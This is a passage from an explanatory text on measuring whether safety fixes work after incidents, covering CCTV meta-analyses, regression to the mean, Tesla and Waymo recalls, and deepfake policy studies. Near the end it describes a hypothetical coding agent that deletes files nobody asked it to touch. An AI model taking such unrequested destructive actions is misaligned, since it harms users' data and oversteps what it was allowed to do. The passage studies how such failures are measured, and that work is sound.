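Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two other communities that Reddit banned, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to the websites their members set up. They compared activity on Reddit before each move with activity on the new site afterwards. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. However, the users who moved with r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before, which a count of posts alone would have missed. The researchers could not count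 members who went somewhere other than the new sites.

A hacker can probably switch AI models more easily than a community can move, because the hacker doesn't need anyone else to switch too. If one company turns them away, they could download an open model and run it without that company's safeguards, or buy access to a commercial model from a reseller. If the company closes their account, they might even return to the same model through another person's account.

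These alternatives make displacement possible, but their existence does not show how much misuse any one safeguard displaces. Some attackers may use open models because they are cheap, without ever having tried a better-protected one. Measuring displacement would require knowing how many people a safeguard turned away, how many of them went elsewhere and what they managed to do there.

### Measuring harm across systems

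Displacement also makes a rival's product a less reliable comparison for judging an AI fix. Suppose two chatbots each give 1,000 answers a month that help someone break into a computer. One company adds a safeguard that cuts its chatbot's count to 600, but half of the 400 lost answers reappear on the other chatbot, raising its count to 1,200. Usage is otherwise unchanged.

relative effect = (1,000 × 1,200) ÷ (600 × 1,000) = 2.0

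Harmful answers fell by 40 per cent on the company's own product, from 1,000 to 600, but rose from 1,000 to 1,200 on the rival's. Using the rival's product as the comparison makes the safeguard seem to have halved the harm, but across both products the reduction was 10 per cent, from 2,000 answers to 1,800. If the rival's product is instead treated as a buffer, the area to which harm might move, and nothing else changed, the displacement quotient is −0.5. This means that the rise on the rival's product offset half of the reduction on the company's own.

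An evaluator should therefore report harm on the system that the company fixed, to show whether the safeguard works as designed, and harm across all the systems that the same people could use, to show whether the public is safer. The second measure should account for severity, since 200 answers from a weaker model may do less damage than 200 from a stronger one.

No single company can see the second outcome in its own logs. Companies could pool their counts of the same kind of misuse if they defined and detected it the same way, but the total would still omit misuse of open models that attackers run on their own computers. Counting harm to victims, such as computer break-ins, covers every model. But that count also includes attacks made without AI, and one company's safeguard may change it by too little to detect, as with the crimes that might have moved across Montevideo.

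## Combining many studies

Most of the English camera schemes gave results too imprecise to show whether the cameras had helped. Meta-analysis averages the results of many studies so that chance errors partly cancel out. It is usually part of a systematic review, in which researchers search for every study of a question and publish their rules for accepting or rejecting each one. Errors that most of the studies share do not cancel out, and they are the main worry for measures adopted after incidents.

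### From separate results to one average

Reviewers begin by deciding which studies to accept. In 2002, Welsh and Farrington accepted only studies in which cameras were the main measure, crimes were counted before and after in both a treated area and a comparable untreated one, and each area had at least 20 crimes beforehand. They said 20 was probably too low. If all four counts are 20, the usual variance formula gives an interval from 0.42 to 2.4 around a relative effect of 1, so the study could miss a halving or a doubling of crime.

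For their next review, *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime* (2008), Welsh and Farrington found 94 evaluations. They could not obtain two and rejected 48 others, mostly because there was no comparison area. They listed the rejected studies so that readers could check the decisions.

The reviewers then take one result from each study, so that a study reporting ten types of crime does not count ten times. Welsh and Farrington generally used total crime, and preferred a comparison area that did not border the area with cameras. Such choices can change the result a good deal. The Borough scheme, for example, looked much worse when compared with the whole police division than with the neighbouring streets.

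Next, each result gets a weight equal to 1 divided by its variance, so precise studies count for more. Here are three invented studies, with variances that already allow for overdispersion.

| Study | Relative effect | Natural logarithm | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 2.0 | 0.693 | 0.04 | 25 |
| Town centre | 1.0 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Housing estate | 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.02 | 50 |

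average = (25 × 0.693 + 100 × 0 + 50 × 0.182) ÷ 175 = 0.151

Converting this back from logarithms gives a relative effect of 1.16, or 14 per cent less crime than expected. The standard error is 1 ÷ √175, or 0.076, which gives a 95 per cent interval from just above 1.00 to 1.35.

This is a fixed-effect average. It assumes that cameras have the same true effect everywhere and that the three results differ only by chance. To test that, reviewers take each result's distance from the average, square it, multiply it by the study's weight and add up the answers. The total, called Q, is 9.7 here. Chance alone would give about 2 (the number of studies minus one), and would produce a Q this large less than one time in a hundred. A related measure, I², is the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain:

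I² = (Q − 2) ÷ Q = 7.7 ÷ 9.7 = 79%

A random-effects average assumes instead that the true effect differs from place to place, with a variance called τ². The usual estimate is:

τ² = (Q − 2) ÷ (sum of weights − sum of squared weights ÷ sum of weights) = 7.7 ÷ (175 − 75) = 0.077

Adding 0.077 to each study's variance changes the weights to 8.6, 11.5 and 10.3. The average rises to 1.29, and the interval widens to between 0.91 and 1.84, so the result is no longer significant.

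The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty when the effect really differs between places. But the new weights also double the car park's share of the total, from 14 to 28 per cent. Small studies are the most affected by regression to the mean, and probably the most likely to go unpublished when the result is disappointing. A random-effects average can therefore be more biased than a fixed-effect one, even though its interval allows for more chance variation.

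### What the CCTV reviews found

The same small group of criminologists has carried out the main reviews of CCTV. The latest full review, *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019), covers 40 years of research.

| Review | Evaluations accepted | Evaluations averaged | Relative effect | Reduction in crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 22 | 18 | about 1.04 | 4% |
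| 2008 | 44 | 41 | 1.19 | 16% |
| 2019 | 80 | 76 | 1.14 (interval 1.07 to 1.22) | 12% (interval 7% to 18%) |

The table's 12 per cent for the 2019 result is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.14, but other sources give different percentages. The College of Policing gives 13 per cent. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023) give 10.1 per cent in *CCTV Toolkit technical report* because they first converted the relative effect as if it were an odds ratio, which Wilson has shown it is not.

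The 2008 and 2019 reviews both include 34 British evaluations, while the number from other countries rose from 7 to 42. In the 2008 review, crime fell by 19 per cent in the British studies and did not fall in the others. The average effect may have shrunk between the two reviews partly because more of the studies came from countries where cameras seemed to reduce crime less.

Gaffney and colleagues set out the 2019 results for different groups of studies.

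| Group | Evaluations | Relative effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 | 1.05 to 2.39 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 1.26 | 1.12 to 1.41 |
| Drug crime | 6 | 1.25 | 1.01 to 1.55 |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.34 |
| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.32 |
| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 | 0.95 to 1.16 |
| Disorder | 5 | 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.16 |
| Someone watches the cameras live | 54 | 1.17 | 1.08 to 1.27 |
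| Nobody watches live | 22 at most | 1.02 | 0.95 to 1.08 |
| Cameras alone | 36 | 1.08 | 0.99 to 1.18 |
| Cameras and one other measure | 26 | 1.08 | 0.98 to 1.18 |
| Cameras and several other measures | 14 | 1.51 | 1.22 to 1.88 |

Crime also fell by 12 per cent in residential areas, according to the College of Policing, but the 33 studies of town and city centres showed no significant effect overall. Only two of the ten studies of housing complexes found a significant reduction, and none of the four on public transport did. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, the review found no significant effect in the United States, where 24 of the evaluations took place.

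Car parks have had the largest reduction in crime in every review, at 41 per cent in 2002, 51 in 2008 and 37 in 2019. They include the University of Surrey's car park, listed under Guildford, the university's town. It was the only one of the six car-park schemes in the 2008 average with a result in the wrong direction, though its counts were too small for the result to be significant. Thefts also fell in the car park that the camera did not cover, which probably explains the direction. If Poyner was right that the arrests scared thieves off the whole campus, the scheme reduced theft even though the review counted it as a failure.

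The comparisons between groups are weaker evidence than the averages, because the groups overlap. Of the 14 evaluations that combined cameras with several other measures, 12 were British. None of the British evaluations studied cameras without live monitoring. All six car-park schemes in the 2008 review also included other measures, such as better lighting or guards. British location, live monitoring and extra measures therefore tend to occur together, so a simple comparison cannot show which accounts for the larger effect.

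The evidence for live monitoring is also less certain than it looks. Gaffney and colleagues report a difference between watched and unwatched cameras with p < 0.001, but the two intervals in the table imply a p-value of about 0.01. The reported value is probably lower because the test assumed a fixed effect within each group.

The row for cameras alone is the most relevant to a council that plans to buy only cameras. It suggests a fall of about 8 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise.

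Even that would be a poor forecast for any one town. I² for the whole 2019 review was 86 per cent. If the studies were about equally precise, this figure and the published interval imply a τ of roughly 0.27, with true effects in individual places mostly between about 0.7 and 1.9. Crime in the next town could then nearly halve or rise by about 40 per cent. Some of this spread must come from flaws in the studies rather than real differences between towns, but the reviewers' figures do not show how much.

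The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists a 2020 paper by the same team, also based on 76 studies, which found the largest reductions where security staff operated the cameras. The team's *The internationalisation of cctv surveillance* (2022) covers the worldwide spread of cameras and of research on them.

### When every study follows a bad year

Suppose the cameras in the three invented places had no effect. Each council bought them after a year in which crime was 20 per cent above its usual level, and crime then returned to normal. The comparison areas had no spike. Apart from chance, the estimated relative effect in each study will be 1.2.

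| Studies | Relative effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Car park | 1.2 | 0.81 to 1.78 |
| Town centre | 1.2 | 0.99 to 1.46 |
| Housing estate | 1.2 | 0.91 to 1.58 |
| All three combined | 1.2 | 1.03 to 1.39 |
| 30 such studies combined | 1.2 | 1.15 to 1.26 |
| 300 such studies combined | 1.2 | 1.18 to 1.22 |

The correct answer is 1, meaning that the cameras have no effect. Each study's interval includes 1, so a careful reader of any one study would not conclude that cameras work. But the combined interval excludes 1, and adding more studies makes the wrong answer look more certain.

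The usual checks would not reveal the problem, because studies that all share the same error produce similar estimates, and I² would be close to zero. If the spikes varied in size, a random-effects model would give a wider interval, still centred on the wrong value.

The 2019 average of 1.14 is small enough that regression to the mean could explain it. If crime had been 14 per cent above its usual level in the treated areas before the cameras were installed, and at its usual level in the comparison areas, cameras with no effect would have produced the same figure. Welsh and Farrington acknowledged in 2008 that few of their studies had tried to control for regression to the mean.

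It is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because crime fell so much in the Hawkeye car parks and also fell in the natural experiments in Stockholm and Medellín. Where authorities responded to a lasting rise in crime, the bias would be in the opposite direction, and the two biases could partly cancel out. Nobody can calculate the net bias from the published averages, because they do not group the studies by the reason each place got cameras.

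### Whether weaker designs give better results

Reviewers can at least check whether results depend on study design. In *Research Design Influence on Study Outcomes in Crime and Justice*, Welsh, Peel and colleagues (2011) did this for 136 evaluations of measures to increase surveillance in public places. They ranked the studies by strength of design and by how favourable the result was, and found that studies with weaker designs tended to report more favourable results. Weisburd and colleagues (2001) had already found the same for criminal justice research in general.

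The correlation between the strength of an evaluation's design and its result was −0.175 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a p-value of 0.029. Among pairs of evaluations that differed in both design and result, the one with the weaker design had the better result at least 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if design made no difference. This is a modest tendency, and many studies with weak designs reported failures.

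Regression to the mean would produce such a pattern, because a study with no comparison area cannot correct even for a spike that affected the whole city. But the correlation could have other causes. Weak designs may be more common where measures work better, or among people who want to show that their own scheme succeeded.

None of the 136 studies was randomised, so they provide little evidence of how far the results of the better designs among them are from the truth. They do support rejecting the weakest studies. According to Piza and colleagues, more than 55 per cent of the studies in this research lacked a comparable untreated area, so they would have failed the reviews' minimum standard.

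### The low rating and the reviewers' defence

The 2019 review by Piza and colleagues has received very different marks for quality. The College of Policing calls its evidence of an effect "very strong", but 3ie (the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation) gives the review a "low" confidence rating in its online map of research on crime, courts and policing. *A summary report on evidence for effective Rule of Law* (3ie, 2022) describes the map, which covers 118 systematic reviews and 656 individual evaluations and rates confidence in each review as high, medium or low.

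A "low" rating from 3ie is a judgement of the reviewers' methods and does not mean that cameras fail. 3ie's *Checklist for making judgements about how much confidence to place* (2019) covers, for example, whether the reviewers stated their rules for accepting studies, searched widely enough and assessed each study's quality. The map's entry for the CCTV review doesn't include the checklist answers that led to the review's rating.

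The reasons were probably close to those Gaffney and colleagues gave when they also rated the review "low", using a similar checklist called AMSTAR2. The article had no table describing the included studies. It analysed whether unfavourable results had gone unpublished, but did not otherwise assess each study's risk of bias. It also did not say whether two people had independently searched for and screened the studies.

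Some of these are faults of reporting, which would fit 3ie's other ratings. The map rates the 2008 review by Welsh and Farrington, a 73-page report with tables of accepted and rejected studies, as "high". *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Welsh and Farrington, 2009), a 30-page journal article, reports the same 16 per cent reduction but is rated "low". The cameras and the crime counts had hardly changed, so the ratings probably differ because the article had less room for detail.

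The missing assessment of bias is a more serious fault, because without it a reader cannot tell how many of the 76 results could have been affected by regression to the mean. An assessment could have recorded, for each study, whether the area had just had a bad year and whether the comparison area had too. The 2008 review's "high" rating doesn't remove this problem, since a review can follow every rule of good practice and still average biased studies.

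Welsh and Farrington's minimum standard is a design with before-and-after counts in a treated area and a comparable one. Citing Cook and Campbell, and Shadish and colleagues, they argue that this is the least that anyone can interpret. The design can rule out many other explanations, including a general trend in crime or a change in how the police record it, provided that these affect both areas. They acknowledge that its two main remaining problems are differences between the areas and regression to the mean.

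The reviewers also had little choice, because when they wrote the 2008 review they knew of no randomised experiment on CCTV and crime. A stricter rule might have left them with almost nothing to review. That is a good reason to accept non-randomised studies, but not to treat them all alike. The reviewers could have calculated a separate average for studies with several years of data from before the cameras were installed, or for those in which the areas were not chosen for a recent rise in crime.

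Too few evaluators collected long series of crime counts before and after each measure. Welsh and Farrington asked for such data in 2008. Welsh, Farrington and Douglas (2021) used the same minimum standard to review studies of lighting in *Effectiveness of Street Lighting in Preventing Crime in Public Places*. They found a 14 per cent reduction in crime across 17 studies, and noted that many of their recommendations from 14 years earlier, including the one for longer series, were still needed.

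### What a review of AI safety measures would need

A similar review for AI would need results that can sensibly be averaged. Reviewers should not average a fall in blocked ambulances with a fall in dangerous medical advice, because the average would have no clear meaning. Companies can, however, detect dangerous answers in different ways. If one company's detector finds half of them and another's finds a tenth, each company can still report a valid relative effect, as long as its detector stays the same before and after the measure and works equally well on the comparison group. Reviewers would also need the four underlying counts and the amount of use in each period.

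Companies would have to publish disappointing results as well as good ones. Suppose many companies test a safeguard that does nothing, with a standard error of 0.2 on the logarithm of the relative effect. If they publish only relative effects above 1, about half of the results will appear, and their average will be 1.17. That is larger than the 2019 average for CCTV, but it comes entirely from chance and selective publication. If companies publish only statistically significant successes, the average will be about 1.6.

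If companies entered each evaluation in a public register before they knew the result, along with the outcome they planned to use, reviewers could see how many evaluations were never published. Reviewers of CCTV research can only guess at that number.

The register should also record why the company adopted the measure, when it made the decision and what its incident counts were over the previous months. Reviewers could then separate the measures that followed a spike in incidents from those that came with a scheduled release. If the first group had an average relative effect of 1.5 and the second 1.1, regression to the mean would probably explain much of the gap, although companies might also save their strongest measures for emergencies. This information is easy to record at the time, but the CCTV reviewers' experience suggests that it is very hard to reconstruct ten years later.

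Finally, the review would need enough independent cases. If effects varied as much between AI products as they seem to between camera schemes, and each study had a standard error of 0.2, the review would need about 50 studies for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average reduction of 12 per cent. About four would be enough in principle to detect an average reduction of 40 per cent, but four are too few to estimate how much the effects vary.

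Studies of ten products may not give ten independent estimates, because several of the products may run on the same underlying model, use the same supplier's filter or respond to the same scandal in the same week. If the errors in the estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times what it would be if they were independent. The ten studies would then contain about as much information as two independent ones.

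## Judging AI fixes made after incidents

Some of the fullest public records of AI fixes concern cars, because American safety regulators publish documents from their investigations. To judge a fix, an evaluator needs to know what prompted it, what people counted afterwards, what they used as the counterfactual and what else changed. The possibility that a fix followed a temporary spike in incidents makes some of the cases below much harder to judge but hardly matters in others.

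### Tesla's unexpected braking

Starting in late 2021, more and more owners of new Teslas complained to NHTSA that their cars had braked for no apparent reason while cruise control or Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. Typically a car lost 10 to 20 mph within three seconds on a fast road with nothing in front of it, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022, and Tesla released two software updates in February and March to address the problem.

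The investigation lasted more than four years. NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), says that reports had "dissipated substantially". Most of the figures below come from it.

| Period | Complaints to NHTSA | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2021 | 99 | 13 |
| 1 January to 16 February 2022 | 215 | 140 |
| 17 February 2022 to the end of 2023 | 801 | 36 |
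| 2024 | 45 | 4 |
| 2025 | 19 | 1.6 |
| 2026, to late June | 3 | 0.5 |

The 801 is the total of 1,182 minus the other rows. This assumes that all the figures count the same set of complaints, which is uncertain. The notice that opened the case, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), gives 354 complaints over the previous nine months, while the closing document gives 314 for the same date.

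Complaints clearly fell, but we cannot tell from these figures whether the updates were the reason. About two thirds of all the complaints, 801, arrived in the 22 months after the investigation opened. At the rate of early 2022, owners would have sent that many in less than six months. Complaints may therefore have dropped as soon as the cars got the updates and continued at a lower level, or they may have stayed high all summer and dropped later for another reason. Monthly counts would help to settle this, but the closing document does not include them.

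NHTSA also points out that complaints coincided with an earlier recall, the opening of the investigation and several media reports. Tesla therefore released its updates when publicity was probably near its peak, and complaints would have fallen from there even if the cars had kept braking unexpectedly. Owners who had already complained had little reason to do so again. Others may have got used to pressing the accelerator when the car braked, or stopped using cruise control.

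Publicity is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because complaints in 2025 were almost 90 per cent below the 2021 average, which predates the investigation. But by 2025 the cars had also received other software. For example, Tesla changed Autopilot on the same models through a recall in December 2023, just before the first year with few complaints.

The braking does not appear to have been due to chance. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data matched a design change in mid-2021, when Tesla stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone. A fault caused by a design change would probably have lasted until Tesla corrected it, so the temporary part of the spike more likely came from the reporting than from the braking.

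Tesla's own records would be better evidence. The company had 25,731 reports of the problem, about 22 for every complaint to NHTSA. If it also logged sudden braking, it could calculate the rate per million miles on cruise control before and after each update. NHTSA asked Tesla for data in 2022 and again in 2024, but the closing document contains no rate per mile.

NHTSA could close the case without such a rate because it had found no collisions and considered the danger to drivers low. It added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect exists. Anyone who cites the case as proof that the updates worked is claiming more than the agency did.

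### Tesla's Autopilot recall

The early count made Tesla's December 2023 Autopilot fix look bad. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. It eventually found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, in which 14 people died, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*. Tesla then recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update meant to prevent drivers from misusing the system, partly by adding warnings.

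By 25 April 2024, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes since the update. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes the agency's new inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

Twenty crashes in four and a half months do not show that the update failed, because nobody knows how many the same cars would have had with the old software. The 467 earlier crashes cannot serve as a baseline, because they span several years and NHTSA did not adjust either count for the miles driven on Autopilot.

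NHTSA also had evidence besides crash counts. It opened the inquiry partly because of the results of preliminary tests it ran on updated cars. In May 2024 it told Tesla that it could find no difference between the warnings drivers got before and after the recall. It planned to examine whether the warnings were adequate, especially when something covers the driver-facing camera.

This is much better evidence than the 20 crashes. Unchanged warnings cannot have made drivers more attentive, whether crashes were rising or falling before the recall. But if the warnings had come sooner or more often, NHTSA would still have had to find out whether drivers responded to them. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automated vehicles, told the Associated Press that a driver can face the road and still be thinking about something else.

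One part of the update made the car slow down more noticeably when Autopilot switched off. Drivers had to turn this feature on, and could easily turn it off. If one driver in ten used it and it halved their crashes, total crashes would fall by only 5 per cent. Testing the feature alone would show that it worked but not how many drivers used it, so NHTSA asked Tesla how many had turned it on.

Later crash figures would not isolate the recall's effect either, because Tesla released further updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads and one for high-speed turn lanes. Regression to the mean is a smaller concern, since the recall followed more than two years of investigation rather than one bad month.

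### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until children have finished getting on or off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, traces some of its cars' failure to stay stopped to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

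Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

Because Waymo knew the cause, the counterfactual is easier to estimate than in most cases. The faulty code would have stayed in the cars until somebody changed it, so r, the fraction of the spike that would have persisted without the fix, was probably close to 1. Regression to the mean is therefore not the main worry.

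Without the engineers' explanation, the timing of the rise in violations would have been poor evidence that the faulty software release caused it. Austin's school year began on 19 August, one day before the release. Few school buses run during the summer holidays, so violations would have risen in late August with any software.

Austin's school district has the most useful count because its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing illegally. No bus driver had reported a Waymo car to the district, and it searched its footage only after an incident in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Because the district also searched older footage, it could count violations from before the publicity in the same way as later ones.

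FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district found 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. The total was 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

| | 19 August to 14 November | 15 November to mid-January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
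| Violations | 19 | 5 | −74% |
| Violations per week | 1.5 | 0.6 | −63% |
| Violations per school day | 0.31 | 0.17 | −46% |

The last row assumes about 62 school days in the first period and 30 in the second, which included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. Allowing for the holidays reduces the apparent improvement from three quarters to less than half. The counts are also so small that the 95 per cent interval runs from an 80 per cent fall to a 46 per cent rise, even assuming no overdispersion.

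Waymo said in December that it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The Austin figures are consistent with both a meaningful improvement and no improvement.

The figures also don't account for changes in the number of cars. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October, it estimated that 2,000 cars were affected (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), but the recall covered 3,067. The first number may have been too low, but if the fleet was growing, the risk per car fell by more than the table suggests.

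Human drivers would make a good comparison group because they pass the same buses in front of the same cameras. Austin recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Comparing the change in human drivers' violations with the change in Waymo's would remove the effect of school holidays and of any change in the cameras, but not the effect of Waymo running more or fewer cars in Austin.

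Waymo chose a different comparison with human drivers. A company spokesperson says in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that its cars have one twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. This may be true, but it measures a different harm and doesn't show whether the update worked.

The update could not have prevented every violation, because the faulty release did not cause them all. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations probably had another cause. According to Education Week (2026), Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a period that begins before the faulty release.

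One later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were getting on, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. Correcting the code that had made cars drive on by themselves would not have prevented this violation.

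An evaluator also has to use the right start date. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had finished updating the cars, so using the recall date as the start would put those weeks of corrected driving in the "before" period. Even NHTSA did not know at first that the correction existed. On 24 November the head of its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed one (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

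In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The public filing hides the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

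Without the total number of incidents and their dates, knowing that most came after the update doesn't show whether it worked. The update came about three months into the 2025 school year, and about nine more months of school passed before the new inquiry. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, most incidents would come after the update unless the update had cut the rate by more than two thirds.

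But Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). If the incidents also stopped then, those after the update all happened within about three months of school. If most of the incidents came after the update, that would then mean the update had hardly reduced the rate. Citations are an incomplete record, though, since the first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to one.

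The lack of citations since March still suggests a large improvement. At the rate seen between November and January, Austin alone would have had about 17 violations in the roughly 100 school days from March to early November. If Waymo's cars kept driving near school buses there, a change after January, such as later software or better answers from remote workers, probably helped, so the improvement should not be credited to the November update.

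NHTSA can judge the recall without estimating a counterfactual, because a recall is supposed to remove a defect. The agency can check whether the original fault caused each later incident. One clear case would show that the fix was incomplete, even if violations had fallen by 90 per cent.

### Policy events in the AI Incident Database

Judging a government policy or a whole industry's response is harder, because there is no single piece of code to inspect. Abraham and colleagues tried with their 17 before-and-after tests on self-driving cars, and none gave a significant result.

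The tests had almost no chance of detecting an effect, because an average six-month period contained only about four incidents. Even if an event had ended all incidents, a typical result would be p = 0.11, before any correction for running 17 tests.

One of the 17 is a clear example of endogenous adoption. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot died in May 2016, and NHTSA issued its first policy on automated vehicles that September. The incident count rose by 0.84 standard deviations around the crash and fell by 1.17 around the policy, or about six incidents over half a year. The baseline for the policy includes the months just after the crash, when incidents were unusually frequent, so the count would probably have fallen even without the policy.

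Two other tests are effectively the same test, because Uber's fatal crash and its decision to suspend testing both happened in March 2018 and the data are monthly. Both tests give a fall of 0.68. That fall supports the expectation that a suspension might lower the count, but contradicts the expectation that a fatal crash might raise it.

### Did TikTok's policy reduce deepfakes?

Abraham and colleagues also tested 22 laws, standards and company policies on deepfakes, and concluded that a TikTok policy update in August 2020 significantly reduced the risk. Their measure is the gap between the actual number of incidents and the number that a statistical model predicts from the date, media attention and the availability of deepfake software. The table shows four of their results in standard deviations, using three months of data on each side of the event.

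| Event | Before | After | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes, September 2019 | −0.54 | −1.08 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's deepfake detection contest, December 2019 | −1.42 | +0.35 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California's deepfake laws, January 2020 | −1.08 | +0.01 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok's policy update, August 2020 | +0.05 | −1.73 | −1.78 | 0.002 |

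The fall after TikTok's update is about as large as the rise after Facebook's contest, and it returned the measure to roughly its level in autumn 2019. Both changes could be ordinary ups and downs, but Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest led people to discover more deepfakes, and they credit TikTok with preventing them.

The database contains only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month from this period. At 0.25 a month, almost half of all three-month periods would have no incidents. About a quarter of randomly chosen dates would have at least one incident in the three months before and none in the three months after. The apparent success of TikTok's policy may therefore depend on one or two news stories.

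The average number of incidents rose from 0.2 a month in the years before July 2020 to 0.3 a month in the 20 months starting that July. The adjusted measure still fell, because the model's prediction rose by more than the count did. If the model overstates how many incidents the spread of deepfake software should cause, the measure will show a fall in risk that did not happen.

A p-value of 0.002 seems surprising with so little data. The test compares three monthly values with three others, relative to how much the values vary within each group. To get a p-value that low, the standard deviation within the groups can be no more than about 0.3. Months without incidents could easily produce so little variation. When the count is zero three times in a row, the measure changes only as fast as the model's prediction, so three empty months enter the test as three precise measurements.

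The result also depends on how Abraham and colleagues handled those empty months. Their formula takes the logarithm of the count, and zero has no logarithm, so they must have replaced zero with another number. The smaller that number, the safer an empty month would look.

The test also assumes that the months are independent, but low values came in long runs. An algorithm for finding lasting shifts put the start of a low period at July 2020, the month before TikTok's update. In a more detailed version of the same analysis, Abraham and colleagues label the period from July 2020 to September 2021 "COVID-era suppression". They thus give two explanations for what may be the same fall. The July date is too rough to show that the fall came before the policy. Every shift the algorithm found in the deepfake series comes a multiple of five months after the series begins, which suggests that it checked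 only every fifth month.

There was no comparison group either. TikTok's policy could directly affect only deepfakes on TikTok, while the database covers all platforms. An evaluator could compare incidents on TikTok with incidents elsewhere, but with about one incident every four months, they would have almost nothing to compare.

Abraham and colleagues conclude from the result that platform policies can reduce deepfakes, while international agreements and broad laws cannot. Their other results give little support to this. Facebook banned deepfakes in January 2020, the month California's laws took effect, so the same calculation would show a rise of 1.09 for the ban. When they grouped the early laws with the platform bans and used six-month periods, risk rose significantly, which they attribute to a trend already under way.

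That is a reasonable explanation, but they should then have considered whether a similar one accounts for TikTok's fall. They do warn in their appendix that policies are not randomly assigned and that the results are only descriptive. Nobody can tell from these data whether TikTok's policy worked or failed.

### When the reason for a fix matters

The bias from adopting a fix in response to incidents was probably large for the complaints about Tesla's braking, which publicity had increased, and for the incidents before NHTSA's 2016 policy. It was probably small for Waymo's school-bus fault, because engineers had traced the fault to code that would have stayed in the cars without a fix.

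An AI developer can sometimes trace a rise in incidents to a particular software release, whereas a council can rarely be as sure why car thefts rose. Knowing the cause lets the developer say much more confidently what would have happened without the fix. If it cannot find a cause, it should seriously consider that the rise was due to chance or publicity.

A direct test of the fix compares the old and new versions of a system in the same situation. This avoids the bias because the result doesn't depend on how many incidents came before the fix or why the company acted. NHTSA's comparison of Autopilot warnings is an example. Waymo also tested its fix before installing it. Its recall report mentions "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests or give their results, so outsiders cannot check them.

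Direct tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 over two further faults. One was that cars failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. As with the school-bus fault, the cars stopped correctly and then set off too soon, but a test that used only school buses would have missed this fault. A test also cannot show how often cars meet such situations on real roads, so an evaluator who wants to know how much harm a fix prevents still has to count incidents.

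## Building a comparison into the release of an AI fix

A software company can keep the old version of an AI system, run it beside the new one and choose which users get each. This comes close to observing the same period both with and without the fix, which a council cannot do for a street where it installs cameras.

Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on a user's computer. The agent deletes files that nobody asked it to touch about 20 times per million tasks, or about 200 times in a usual month of 10 million tasks. After a month with 300 wrong deletions, the company writes a safeguard that checks each deletion before the agent carries it out. If the company gives the safeguard to everyone at once, it will be in the same position as the council.

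### Rerunning the old and new versions

In a replay test, the company runs the old and new versions on the same recorded or constructed inputs and counts each version's failures. The test shows what the new software changes when everything else stays the same.

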